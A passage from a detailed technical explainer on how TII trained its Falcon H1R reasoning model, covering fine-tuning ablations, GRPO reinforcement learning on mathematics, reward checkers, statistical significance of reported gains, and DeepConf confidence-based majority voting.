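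| Other | 220,000 | 1.9 billion | 6.4% | 8,600 |

TII trained the model on this data for three epochs, or complete passes, totaling about 90 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the 12 trillion tokens it had used to train the base model.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Examples | 3.1 million |
| Epochs | 3 |
| Examples per update (batch size) | 512 |
| Context length | 36K tokens |
| GPUs | 256 H100s |
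| Peak learning rate | 1024 × 10⁻⁶ (about 0.001) |
| Warm-up | First 4% of updates |

Because the examples are so long, TII split each one across two GPUs. The 256 GPUs therefore worked as 128 pairs, and each pair processed four examples per update. TII had to modify the hybrid block's code so that attention and Mamba would still compute correctly on split examples.

In its launch post, TII gives the maximum response length in training as 48,000 tokens, a figure repeated by the technology site VentureBeat. Only a few examples were that long, and Chaabane and colleagues say TII cut off their ends to fit the 36K limit. This removed their final answers, so these examples could teach the model to keep reasoning but not to finish. In its mathematics tests, TII allows answers far longer than any example at this stage.

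The learning rate controls how much the parameters change with each update. TII tried a range of rates on a tenth of its data and found that larger ones consistently gave better results, even above the values typically used in fine-tuning. TII's rates are hard to compare with those of other projects because it used µP, a method that rescales the rate for different parts of the network so that one setting works for models of different sizes.

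In their survey, Yu and colleagues cite a study in which smaller rates gave a better balance between performance on the subjects in the training data and performance on other subjects. Both findings could be correct, because TII chose its rate by scores on reasoning benchmarks, which would not measure whether the model had become worse at something else.

TII doesn't report testing different numbers of epochs, and three may be too few. Liu and colleagues saw scores rise until the fifth epoch and then level off. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared 128 passes over 400 examples with a single pass over 51,200, which takes the same number of updates. The model trained on repeated examples scored 12 to 26 points higher on AIME and GPQA.

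But TII was also preparing the model for reinforcement learning, and some research in Yu and colleagues' survey suggests that earlier checkpoints are better starting points for it. Liu and colleagues found instead that a stronger fine-tuned model still performed better after reinforcement learning, though by a smaller margin. Three epochs is a reasonable compromise, but nobody outside TII can tell whether five would have been better.

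### Several solutions to the same problem

TII ran ablations, experiments that change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. For nearly all the fine-tuning ablations, it reports which option worked best but gives no scores, so readers can't tell a large effect from a difference of a point or less.

One ablation compared 4, 8 and 12 rollouts per problem. Twelve worked best, with larger gains on harder problems. TII concludes that training on several valid ways to solve a problem helps the model generalize.

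The gain from using 12 rollouts instead of 4 may have simpler explanations. TII doesn't say whether it kept the total number of examples constant. If it used the same problems each time, the set with 12 rollouts could have been three times as large, and its size alone might explain the gain. Extra rollouts also bring in hard problems that would otherwise drop out. If the teacher solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, the chance of getting at least one correct solution is 34% with 4 attempts and 72% with 12.

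Guha and colleagues controlled for dataset size. When they used 1, 4 or 16 answers per question and reduced the number of questions to match, the scores hardly changed. In science, for example, the average scores were 35.5, 35.8 and 35.7 when they kept duplicate questions. They chose 16 because using more answers per question is an easy way to enlarge a dataset when good questions are scarce.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* that 500 problems with 128 rollouts each gave almost the same results as 16,000 problems with four each. Liu and colleagues, who expanded their dataset from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, got larger gains from adding problems than from adding solutions, though both helped. TII's use of many rollouts was therefore sensible, but the evidence that variety explains the gain is weak.

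### Wrong solutions

TII also tested whether to keep solutions with wrong answers. Keeping them brought marginal gains on the hardest problems and almost none on the rest, where they sometimes made training slightly noisier. TII cites OpenThoughts, by Guha and colleagues, in support of keeping some incorrect solutions to hard problems, but that paper's main finding was that removing wrong answers did not help.

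Training on 31,600 randomly selected mathematics examples gave an average score of 64.8 on the mathematics tests, compared with 61.4 for the same number of examples verified by another model. Training on all 63,200 unfiltered examples gave 65.6. Guha and colleagues therefore left out answer checking.

Yu, Liang and colleagues tested this more directly. They had a 4B model from Alibaba write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones, and trained separate models on each set. The models trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on correct ones. This result is striking, even though the comparison probably slightly overstates the value of the wrong solutions, because more of them would come from hard problems.

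Wrong solutions are useful because most of their steps can still be good. An arithmetic slip near the end makes the answer wrong, but the model can still learn from the solution how to break a problem into parts and check its work. Yu, Liang and colleagues trained a 4B base model on wrong solutions, then tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct solutions. If the model were mainly memorising answers, training on wrong ones should have made it worse.

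Similarly, *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that training on traces from a stronger model, even ones that end in a wrong answer, can work better than training on correct solutions written by humans.

These findings are compatible with TII's. Yu, Liang and colleagues found that wrong solutions helped less as the number of correct ones grew. With 512 correct solutions, adding five times as many wrong ones raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%, no doubt partly because the dataset became six times as large. TII had far more data, with over a million examples in mathematics alone. But the same research suggests that TII's strict answer checking, which TII presents as part of its careful data curation, contributed little to the model's scores at this stage.

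### One teacher or several

A model trained on traces from different teachers across subjects, such as mathematics and programming, scored lower than one trained on traces from the best single teacher. It also had higher entropy, meaning that it spread its probabilities over more possible next tokens. TII had expected mixing teachers to make the data more varied and the model more general. It suspects that the teachers' reasoning styles conflicted. TII says it also studied mixing teachers within one subject, but it doesn't report that result separately.

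VentureBeat took this to mean that TII used a single teacher for the final model, which is the natural reading. The style explanation is less certain. TII compared the mixture with the best single teacher, so every trace from another teacher replaced one from the best teacher. The mixture could have performed worse for that reason, even if the teachers' styles were compatible.

The choice of teacher can make a large difference. Guha and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics traces from three teachers and got average mathematics scores of 71.6 with Alibaba's QwQ-32B, 64.8 with DeepSeek-R1 and 49.0 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. QwQ-32B was the best teacher even though DeepSeek-R1 was the stronger model, scoring 8 points higher on GPQA-Diamond and 23 points higher on another science test. Given these gaps, choosing the right teacher probably matters more than whether to use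 one or several.

TII's result is evidence against simply pooling traces from several teachers, but not against newer methods that combine teachers more selectively. Because no teacher is best in every subject, *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) proposes weighting teachers by how well they suit the student model as it learns. In *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026), several teachers build a single trace together, step by step, which should avoid abrupt differences in style between examples.

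### Why mathematics dominates

TII's first mix had an even higher share of mathematics. For the final mix, TII reduced that share slightly and added programming and other reasoning data. This mix performed better than more balanced mixes and those centred on programming, so TII concludes that mathematical reasoning carries over to other subjects better than the reverse. TII did not publish the scores or proportions of the mixes that lost.

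Guha and colleagues fine-tuned models on one subject at a time and tested them on all three, which allows a partial check. These are the average scores with QwQ-32B as the teacher.

| Training data | Mathematics tests | Programming tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 71.6 | 10.9 | 53.2 |
| Programming only | 58.7 | 29.5 | 44.6 |

Training on mathematics did carry over to science better than training on programming did. Between mathematics and programming, though, the results were the reverse of TII's claim. The model trained only on programming came within 13 points of the mathematics model on mathematics, while the mathematics model scored barely a third as much as the programming model on programming. These models started from a different base and were trained on about one-hundredth as many examples as Falcon H1R, so TII's claim may still hold for its own model,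 but it is doubtful as a general rule.

OpenThoughts is also mostly mathematics, with 850,000 examples in that subject, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. Guha and colleagues reused the ratio from their previous dataset, which had worked well, so it does not independently confirm TII's choice. Their final model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025 after fine-tuning alone, while Falcon H1R scored 79.6% at the same stage. The proportion of mathematics can't easily explain this gap, since it was higher in OpenThoughts. Falcon H1R had 2.6 times as many examples and a different base model, and either could be responsible.

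### Counting every token equally

TII gives numbers for only one fine-tuning ablation, which concerns how the GPUs combine their work. In data-parallel training, each GPU (in TII's case, each pair of GPUs) processes different examples and computes its own loss, and the system averages the resulting updates. Ordinarily, each GPU divides its total loss by the number of tokens it processed, so every GPU influences the update equally, however little text it had.

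If one GPU processes a trace of 40,000 tokens and another processes a chat reply of 200, each GPU contributes half of the update. (TII would have cut the trace to 36K tokens, but 40,000 keeps the arithmetic simple.) Each token in the trace has a weight of ½ × 1/40,000, or 0.0000125, and each token in the reply has a weight of ½ × 1/200, or 0.0025. A reply token therefore counts 200 times as much as a trace token, and the reply has half the influence on the update with only about 0.5% of the text.

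TII instead divided by the number of tokens on all GPUs together. For GPU r, the balanced loss is

L⁽ʳ⁾ = R × Σᵢ ℓᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ mᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ / (ε + N)

Here ℓᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ is the loss on token i, and mᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ is 1 if the token counts towards training and 0 if it does not, as with prompt tokens. N is the number of counted tokens across all GPUs, R is the number of GPUs, and ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Multiplying by R cancels the later averaging over the GPUs, which leaves the plain average over all counted tokens.

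In the example, N is 40,200 and R is 2. Suppose the average loss per token is 0.5 on the trace and 2.0 on the reply.

| | GPU with the trace | GPU with the reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 20,000 / 40,000 = 0.5 | 400 / 200 = 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Balanced loss | 2 × 20,000 / 40,200 = 0.995 | 2 × 400 / 40,200 = 0.020 | 0.507 |

With the balanced loss, every token has a weight of 1/40,200, and the trace accounts for 99.5% of the influence. The imbalance in TII's training would usually have been smaller, because each pair of GPUs handled several examples per update. But ordinary averaging would also have given tokens in short reasoning traces more weight than tokens in long ones, and short traces tend to belong to easier problems.

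TII compared the two methods on its final data mix over the first 3,750 updates. With the balanced loss, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 4% to 10% higher throughout. Four points is little more than one AIME problem, but such a consistent advantage is good evidence that the balanced loss works better.

It is less clear how much of the gain from the balanced loss remained at the end of training. If each of the 512 items in a batch was one example, three epochs took about 18,000 updates, and the comparison covers only the first fifth of them. The scores in TII's comparison chart range from about 30% to 65%, well short of the 79.6% the model reached after fine-tuning. The model without the balanced loss might have caught up later.

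Others can also easily reproduce any gain, because TII relied on an update to verl, an open-source training library, that counts tokens correctly across GPUs. The balanced loss gives the same result as processing the whole batch on one very large GPU.

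## How reinforcement learning on mathematics refined the model

After fine-tuning, Falcon H1R solved AIME 2025 problems in 79.6% of its attempts. TII then trained it with reinforcement learning, and the score rose to 83.1%. Chaabane and colleagues wanted this stage to raise pass@1 and control the length of responses.

Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions. TII supplied a problem with a known answer, and the model generated several attempts at it, called rollouts. A checker gave each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise. Training then made the tokens in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed ones less likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because it depends on a program that can verify answers reliably and with little compute. The method works well for mathematics problems with a single known answer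 and for programming tasks that come with tests.

The mathematics checker scores only the final answer, although TII wrote in its launch post that it rewarded "correct reasoning chains". A rollout therefore earns the full reward if two errors cancel out and give the right answer, but nothing if a slip at the end of otherwise correct reasoning makes the answer wrong.

### GRPO step by step

TII used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction. The second model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. GRPO instead samples several rollouts for the same problem and compares each one's reward with their average, so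 it doesn't need the second model.

At each step, TII sampled 16 rollouts for each of 128 problems. At about 20,000 tokens per rollout, that comes to 41 million tokens. Even if each of the 256 GPUs generated 1,000 tokens per second, the speed TII measured for 32 answers at once, this would take two minutes and 40 seconds.

GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout, which is its reward compared with the rest of its group:

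Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

If 12 of the 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433, or about +0.58, and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.75 / 0.433, or about −1.73. The 12 positive advantages add up to about 6.9, and the four negative ones add up to about −6.9.

| Right rollouts out of 16 | Advantage of each right one | Advantage of each wrong one |
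|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a strong effect, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. If all 16 rollouts are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

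The last step is to change the parameters so as to increase this objective, which Chaabane and colleagues take as their starting point:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β KL + γ Entropy

G is the number of rollouts in the group and |oᵢ| is the length of rollout i in tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the updated model gives token t in rollout i, divided by the probability the model gave that token when it generated the rollout. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a good step in a failed solution also becomes less likely. This effect should largely average out over many rollouts, because good steps appear more often in successful solutions.

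The clip limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token stops adding to the objective once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. The last two terms, both optional, are a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one, and an entropy bonus for spreading probability over more tokens.

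TII tried groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts. Increasing the group size from 4 to 16 improved the model's test scores, but 32 took much longer and brought no significant gain. Small groups waste more problems because their rollouts more often all get the same result. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all the rollouts in a group of four are correct in 66% of cases, compared with only 19% for a group of 16.

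TII also sampled at a temperature of 0.85, compared with 0.6 in its tests. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and a higher setting gives more varied rollouts but more mistakes. TII followed *POLARIS*, a training recipe from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, which recommends the range where accuracy has just begun to fall while variety is rising fast. The right value depends on the model, so *POLARIS* started at 1.4 for one model and 0.7 for another.

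### Choosing problems by eight trial rollouts

GRPO learns only from problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others, so TII removed most of the rest before training. It first removed problems that were also in the fine-tuning data and mathematics problems whose answers its checker could not reliably verify. The fine-tuned model then attempted each remaining problem eight times, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt.

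TII removed the problems that the model solved in all eight attempts. An and colleagues had tested this rule on a 7B model with a public set of 40,000 problems. Removing the problems that that model always solved left 26,000 and gave consistently better results. Removing those it solved more than half the time left 19,000 and made training worse, so a problem set can also be too hard.

TII discarded most problems where all eight attempts ran out of tokens, but kept a small random sample. This makes sense because training allowed 48,000 tokens, so some of these problems might still have been solvable. Among the other problems with no correct attempt, it removed those where at least four attempts gave the same answer.

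TII doesn't explain this last rule, but it is probably meant to catch errors in the answer key. Attempts can go wrong in many ways, so four of them seldom reach the same wrong number by chance. If the model keeps answering 60 and the key has 6, the key may well be wrong, in which case training on the problem would penalize correct reasoning. The model might instead be repeating the same mistake, but then it would rarely produce a right answer to learn from. The rule probably removes many bad problems and only a few good ones.

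The remaining unsolved problems were worth keeping. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight trials, but a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 rollouts. A single success among the 16 would have an advantage of almost +4.

### TII's changes to GRPO

TII made five changes to standard GRPO, mostly to prevent unstable training or a loss of variety. It took several from *DAPO* (2025), in which a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published a full training recipe for a 32B model.

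The first change raised the upper clip from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. Under the usual limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one batch, while a token at 90% has no effective limit. Unusual but useful steps therefore become common slowly, and the model's outputs lose variety too early. If a token's probability rises by the maximum in every batch, it takes about 22 batches to go from 1% to 50% under the usual limit and 16 under the higher one. The ByteDance team saw entropy collapse with the usual limit and recover with the higher one.

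In TII's run, the clip affected less than 1% of updates, so the wider limit can't have changed much directly. But the affected tokens may have been the unusual ones that the wider limit was meant to help.

TII also dropped the KL penalty, which DeepSeek had used with a weight of 0.04. The penalty keeps a model close to its starting point so that it doesn't learn to write nonsense that an unreliable judge scores highly. That risk is smaller when a program checks the answers, and a reasoning model has to move a long way from its starting point. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even a small penalty left pass@1 about the same but clearly lowered the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts. TII also left out the entropy bonus because entropy stayed stable without it.

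Truncated importance sampling corrects a mismatch between two pieces of software. Training libraries generate rollouts with fast software such as vLLM but compute the updates with a different program. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the two can give the same token quite different probabilities, even with identical parameters. In extreme cases, one gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. The model then learns from text that, according to the training software, it would not have written. The correction multiplies each token's contribution by

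w = min(p_training / p_generation, 2)

If the training software gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the generation software gave it 0.2, the token's weight in the update is multiplied by 1.5. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, the ratio is 50, and without a cap this one token could dominate the update. TII caps the ratio at 2, which prevents this but makes the correction less exact.

The correction is incomplete in another way. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the weight adjusts only for the next token, not for how likely the training software was to reach that point in the text. Small differences can build up substantially over traces of 20,000 tokens. Another option is to reduce the mismatch itself. An, Li and colleagues did this in *POLARIS V2*, a 2026 follow-up, by switching to a 16-bit format with finer precision.

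TII also added the ordinary fine-tuning loss, but only on the model's own correct rollouts. This speeds up training, because the model imitates its successes directly as well as learning from the comparison within each group. The added loss creates a problem when all 16 rollouts are correct, because it still pushes the model to repeat what it already does well, even though the advantages are zero. TII doesn't report how heavily it weighted this loss.

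The fifth change removes such groups from the batch. TII compared three ways to deal with the gaps: accepting a smaller batch, filling the gaps with copies of useful rollouts, and drawing new problems until the batch was full. The last method, which TII calls backfilling, was the most stable. It often generates more rollouts than the batch needs, so TII cached the surplus and used it in later batches. This cut generation calls by about 30%. Cached rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model, so TII kept the cache small and could refresh it periodically.

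Backfilling is still needed after filtering the problems before training, because the model improves as it trains. Once it solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of the groups of answers for that problem are entirely correct, and the model learns nothing from them.

TII gives no scores for any of these changes, but the ByteDance team added its own changes one at a time and measured AIME 2024 accuracy after each.

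| Training method in *DAPO* | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring rollouts that ran out of tokens | 36% |
| + higher upper clip | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for excessive length | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + replacing groups with no mixed results | 50% |

The measured gains depend on the order in which the changes were added, but replacing the uninformative groups brought the largest gain, while the higher clip added only two points. TII doesn't mention weighting tokens equally. Its formula divides by the length of each rollout, so a token in a long rollout counts for less than one in a short rollout. This is odd because TII had removed a similar imbalance in fine-tuning and found that doing so helped.

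Yue and colleagues doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much. They trained the same model with six methods, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and found only small differences. But their runs used 2,000 problems and rollouts of at most 8,192 tokens, while the changes TII adopted address issues that grow as rollouts and training get longer.

### How TII rewarded each subject

For mathematics, a fast checker first compares the final answer with the known one, as text and as a symbolic expression. If it finds no match, Math-Verify, the program TII also used on the fine-tuning data, checks again. This lets the model still receive its reward if the first check rejects a correct answer because it was written as ½ instead of 0.5, but it can't catch a wrong answer that the first check accepted.

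For programming, the system extracts the code from the response, detects the language and runs the program on a random selection of test cases in an isolated environment. The reward is 1 if the program passes all of them and 0 otherwise. A program with a rare bug may still earn the full reward if the selected cases don't trigger it.

Science answers are harder to check by rule, so TII had a language model judge each one against the correct answer. The judging model can make mistakes, which TII suspects weakened the training signal.

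TII also penalised responses that didn't put the reasoning between its two markers and the answer after them. It intended the penalty to discourage incoherent text and mixed languages too. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek had the same problems with an early version of its R1 model and added a separate reward for keeping to one language. TII's penalty, as described, checks only the structure, so a response that switches languages within the right markers could avoid it.

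None of these rewards gives credit for partial progress. In *POLARIS V2*, An and colleagues gave wrong solutions up to half the full reward if they contained intermediate results that also appeared in correct solutions. This raised their 4B model's AIME 2025 score from 86.5% to 88.0%.

### Why TII trained on mathematics alone

TII compared five ways to combine the subjects. It ran each one until scores stopped improving and reported the best scores. The last column gives the unweighted mean of the three test scores.

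| Reinforcement learning on | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fine-tuned model) | 79.6 | 64.6 | 60.4 | 68.2 |
| Mathematics only | 83.1 | 68.6 | 61.3 | 71.0 |
| Programming only | 79.2 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 69.9 |
| Science only | 77.7 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 67.4 |
| Mathematics, then programming | 82.1 | 69.6 | 62.2 | 71.3 |
| Mathematics and programming mixed | 79.7 | 67.1 | 61.4 | 69.4 |

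Training on mathematics raised the programming score by four points, although this stage included no programming problems. Training on programming raised the programming score by 6.2 points but did not improve the mathematics score. Before the programming stage of the sequential run, TII tested the model on its programming problems again and found that it could now solve many that the fine-tuned version could not.

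Training on mathematics and then programming gave the best average score, by 0.3 points, but TII chose mathematics only because adding the programming stage lowered the average over the wider set of tests in its report. TII doesn't publish the sequential model's scores on those tests. A single stage also takes less compute, and a gain of 0.3 points would hardly justify a second round of training. With mathematics only, nothing in this stage rewarded safe answers.

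### Which differences could be chance

In TII's main tests, an AIME 2025 score rests on 480 attempts (16 at each of 30 problems). If every attempt had the same 83.1% chance of success, the standard error of the score would be

√(0.831 × 0.169 / 480) ≈ 1.7 points

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is at most about 2.5 points for repeated runs on the same 30 problems. The scores vary less than this limit assumes because the model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. If this halves the variance, the standard error is about 1.8 points.

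A common rule is that a difference should be at least twice its standard error, which here means 3.6 to 5 points. On AIME, only the 5.4-point gap between the mathematics-only and science-only runs clearly meets that threshold. The mathematics-only run's leads over the fine-tuned model (3.5 points), the programming-only run (3.9) and the mixed run (3.4) are borderline. The one-point gap between the mathematics-only and sequential runs could easily be due to chance.

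On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, all six results are within 2.5 points of each other. With five attempts per question, the standard error of the difference between two results is up to 2.2 points, so these scores don't show that any run is better than another.

The programming results are more reliable. TII doesn't say how many LiveCodeBench problems it used, but Yue and colleagues used a version with 279. With three attempts at each of 279 problems, the standard error of a difference would be at most 2.3 points. The 6.2-point gain from training on programming would clearly be more than noise, and the 4-point gain from training on mathematics probably would be too.

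Reporting the best observed scores makes the gains look larger than they are. If TII tested five equally good versions of the model during a run, the luckiest one would score one to two points above its true level on AIME. The fine-tuned model's score may be inflated in the same way, but TII doesn't say how it chose that model. During reinforcement learning, TII also chose versions using tests that it later used to compare the model with its rivals.

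Training on mathematics probably helped, since all three scores rose and the average reward climbed steadily during the final run. The size of the benefit on AIME is uncertain, with two points as plausible as 3.5, and it is even less certain for a new set of problems.

### How the gains split between the two stages

The scores fit TII's view that most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. TII gives no AIME 2025 score for the base model, but even if it had scored 20%, fine-tuning would have added about 60 points and reinforcement learning 3.5, less than 6% of the total gain.

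Points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, so the share of errors removed is a fairer measure of improvement. Reinforcement learning removed about 17% of the errors on AIME, 11% on LiveCodeBench and 2% on GPQA-Diamond.

Other projects gained more from reinforcement learning. The model in *DAPO* had no fine-tuning on reasoning traces and went from nearly zero to 50% on AIME 2024. The 4B model in *POLARIS V2* is a closer comparison, since it had already been fine-tuned and scored 82.4% on AIME 2025. Plain GRPO raised its score to 86.5%, a gain close to TII's. Rewards for partial progress and a further round of problem selection then raised it to 91.8%. The selection kept problems on which wrong solutions shared most of their steps with correct ones, so that training could focus on the step where they diverged. Falcon H1R differs in design and training data, but the result suggests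 that TII could have gained much more from reinforcement learning.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A model can score higher because it has learned to solve new problems or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues started a dispute over this in April 2025 by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

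Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves eight of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%, but its pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 80%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, so it could already generate them.

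One possible explanation is that the model learns nothing from a problem under GRPO if it never samples a correct solution, because every advantage is then zero. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces doesn't have this limit, and Yue and colleagues found that it raised pass@k at every k they tested. TII cites their work as its reason for putting fine-tuning first.

The main weakness of pass@k is that it counts lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was correct too. By that measure, the 32B model from *DAPO* beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

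They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and p the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantage of a rollout with sound reasoning is

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β. With α at 0.9, β at 0.3 and p at 0.5, sound rollouts average +0.61 and unsound ones −0.61. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even though some lucky rollouts earn the reward.

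This reply weakens the evidence from mathematics contests but doesn't refute the original finding. Wen and colleagues had an 8B model judge the reasoning, with some manual checks. Yue and colleagues had read solutions themselves and found that, of 25 very hard grade-school problems the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

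Artificial tasks allow a cleaner test because researchers can ensure that a model has not encountered the required strategy before. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model reached a perfect score on one such family of problems after reinforcement learning in stages. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models build new abilities by becoming more reliable at the individual steps. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, too rarely for anyone to have seen that it could solve the problem. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time.

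Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many attempts should count. Going from one success in 27,000 to one in eight is a new ability for someone who takes a single answer from the model. If a system samples hundreds of answers, it matters more whether training has removed rare correct solutions.

The length of training also seems to matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5B model solved only after a short run of reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. The paper concludes that short training mostly brings out existing abilities, while longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports steady gains over a long run, but its model is far larger and the paper doesn't establish where the gains came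 from.

The evidence conflicts for models that, like Falcon H1R, were trained on long traces before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues saw their usual pattern in a 14B programming model trained this way, but pass@k rose in the NVIDIA study by Liu and colleagues.

TII's reinforcement learning more likely made the model more reliable than gave it new abilities, because the gain was small and no teacher supplied new material. The programming problems that became solvable after training on mathematics may point to new abilities, but TII rated difficulty with only eight attempts per problem, too few to show that a model can't solve one. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 85% of cases. TII hasn't published pass@k scores from before and after the training. Sampling a few hundred answers per problem from both versions would test the explanation, preferably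 on programming tasks, where lucky guesses are rare.

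## How sampling many answers and dropping weak ones raises accuracy

Falcon H1R solves AIME 2025 problems in 83.1% of single attempts. When TII sampled 512 attempts, called rollouts, per problem and chose the answer by vote, the score rose to 96.7%, or 29 of the 30 problems. This is a form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on answering a question. Finishing all 512 rollouts would take a lot of computation, so TII used Deep Think with Confidence (DeepConf), which stops a rollout partway if the model's confidence in its output appears low.

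### Majority voting

In a majority vote, the model attempts the same problem many times and the most common final answer wins. The number of votes for an answer a is

V(a) = Σₜ 1[answer(t) = a]

where the bracket counts 1 if rollout t ends in a and 0 if it doesn't.

Voting works because wrong rollouts tend to reach different answers. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. Out of 512 rollouts, about 205 end in the right answer and at most about 51 in any other, so the vote is almost certain to be right. But if the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, the vote will nearly always be wrong, and more rollouts make that more certain. A model can therefore have a high pass@k on a problem, because it sometimes finds the solution, and still get the vote wrong nearly every time.

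This limits what voting can achieve. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size that TII compared with Falcon H1R. On AIME 2025, the model scored 76.9% with single attempts and 82.3% with a vote among 512 attempts. The vote took 401 million tokens over 30 problems, or about 26,000 per attempt.

### How DeepConf measures confidence

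Fu and colleagues, who work at Meta and the University of California San Diego, designed DeepConf to do better than a plain vote with fewer tokens. It needs no extra training, because it uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. For each position i in the text, it takes the k most likely next tokens and computes

Cᵢ = −(1/k) × Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j)

where Pᵢ(j) is the probability of the jth candidate. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the paper, set k to 20.

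C is high when the model is sure. If one token has nearly all the probability, the other 19 candidates have almost none, and the logarithms of tiny probabilities are large negative numbers. With 19 candidates at one in 100 million each, C is about 17.5. If the model instead gives 50% to one token, 30% to another and 1% to each of the remaining 18, C is about 4.2.

Single tokens are too noisy to judge a rollout by, so DeepConf averages C over a sliding window of the latest 2,048 tokens. The rollout's score is its lowest window average:

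C(rollout) = min over all windows of (1/2,048) × Σ Cᵢ

Averaging confidence over the whole text would hide a brief drop. If a rollout of 20,000 tokens has a confidence of 17 except for one stretch of 2,048 tokens at 12, its overall average is still 16.5, but its lowest 2,048-token window averages 12. Fu and colleagues observed that such drops often come with words like "wait" and "think again", and that errors tend to follow.

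Scoring a rollout by its lowest window also lets DeepConf stop weak rollouts early. The minimum can't rise as the rollout gets longer, so once it falls below the threshold, DeepConf can stop the rollout without losing a vote it would have counted.

### From warm-up to vote

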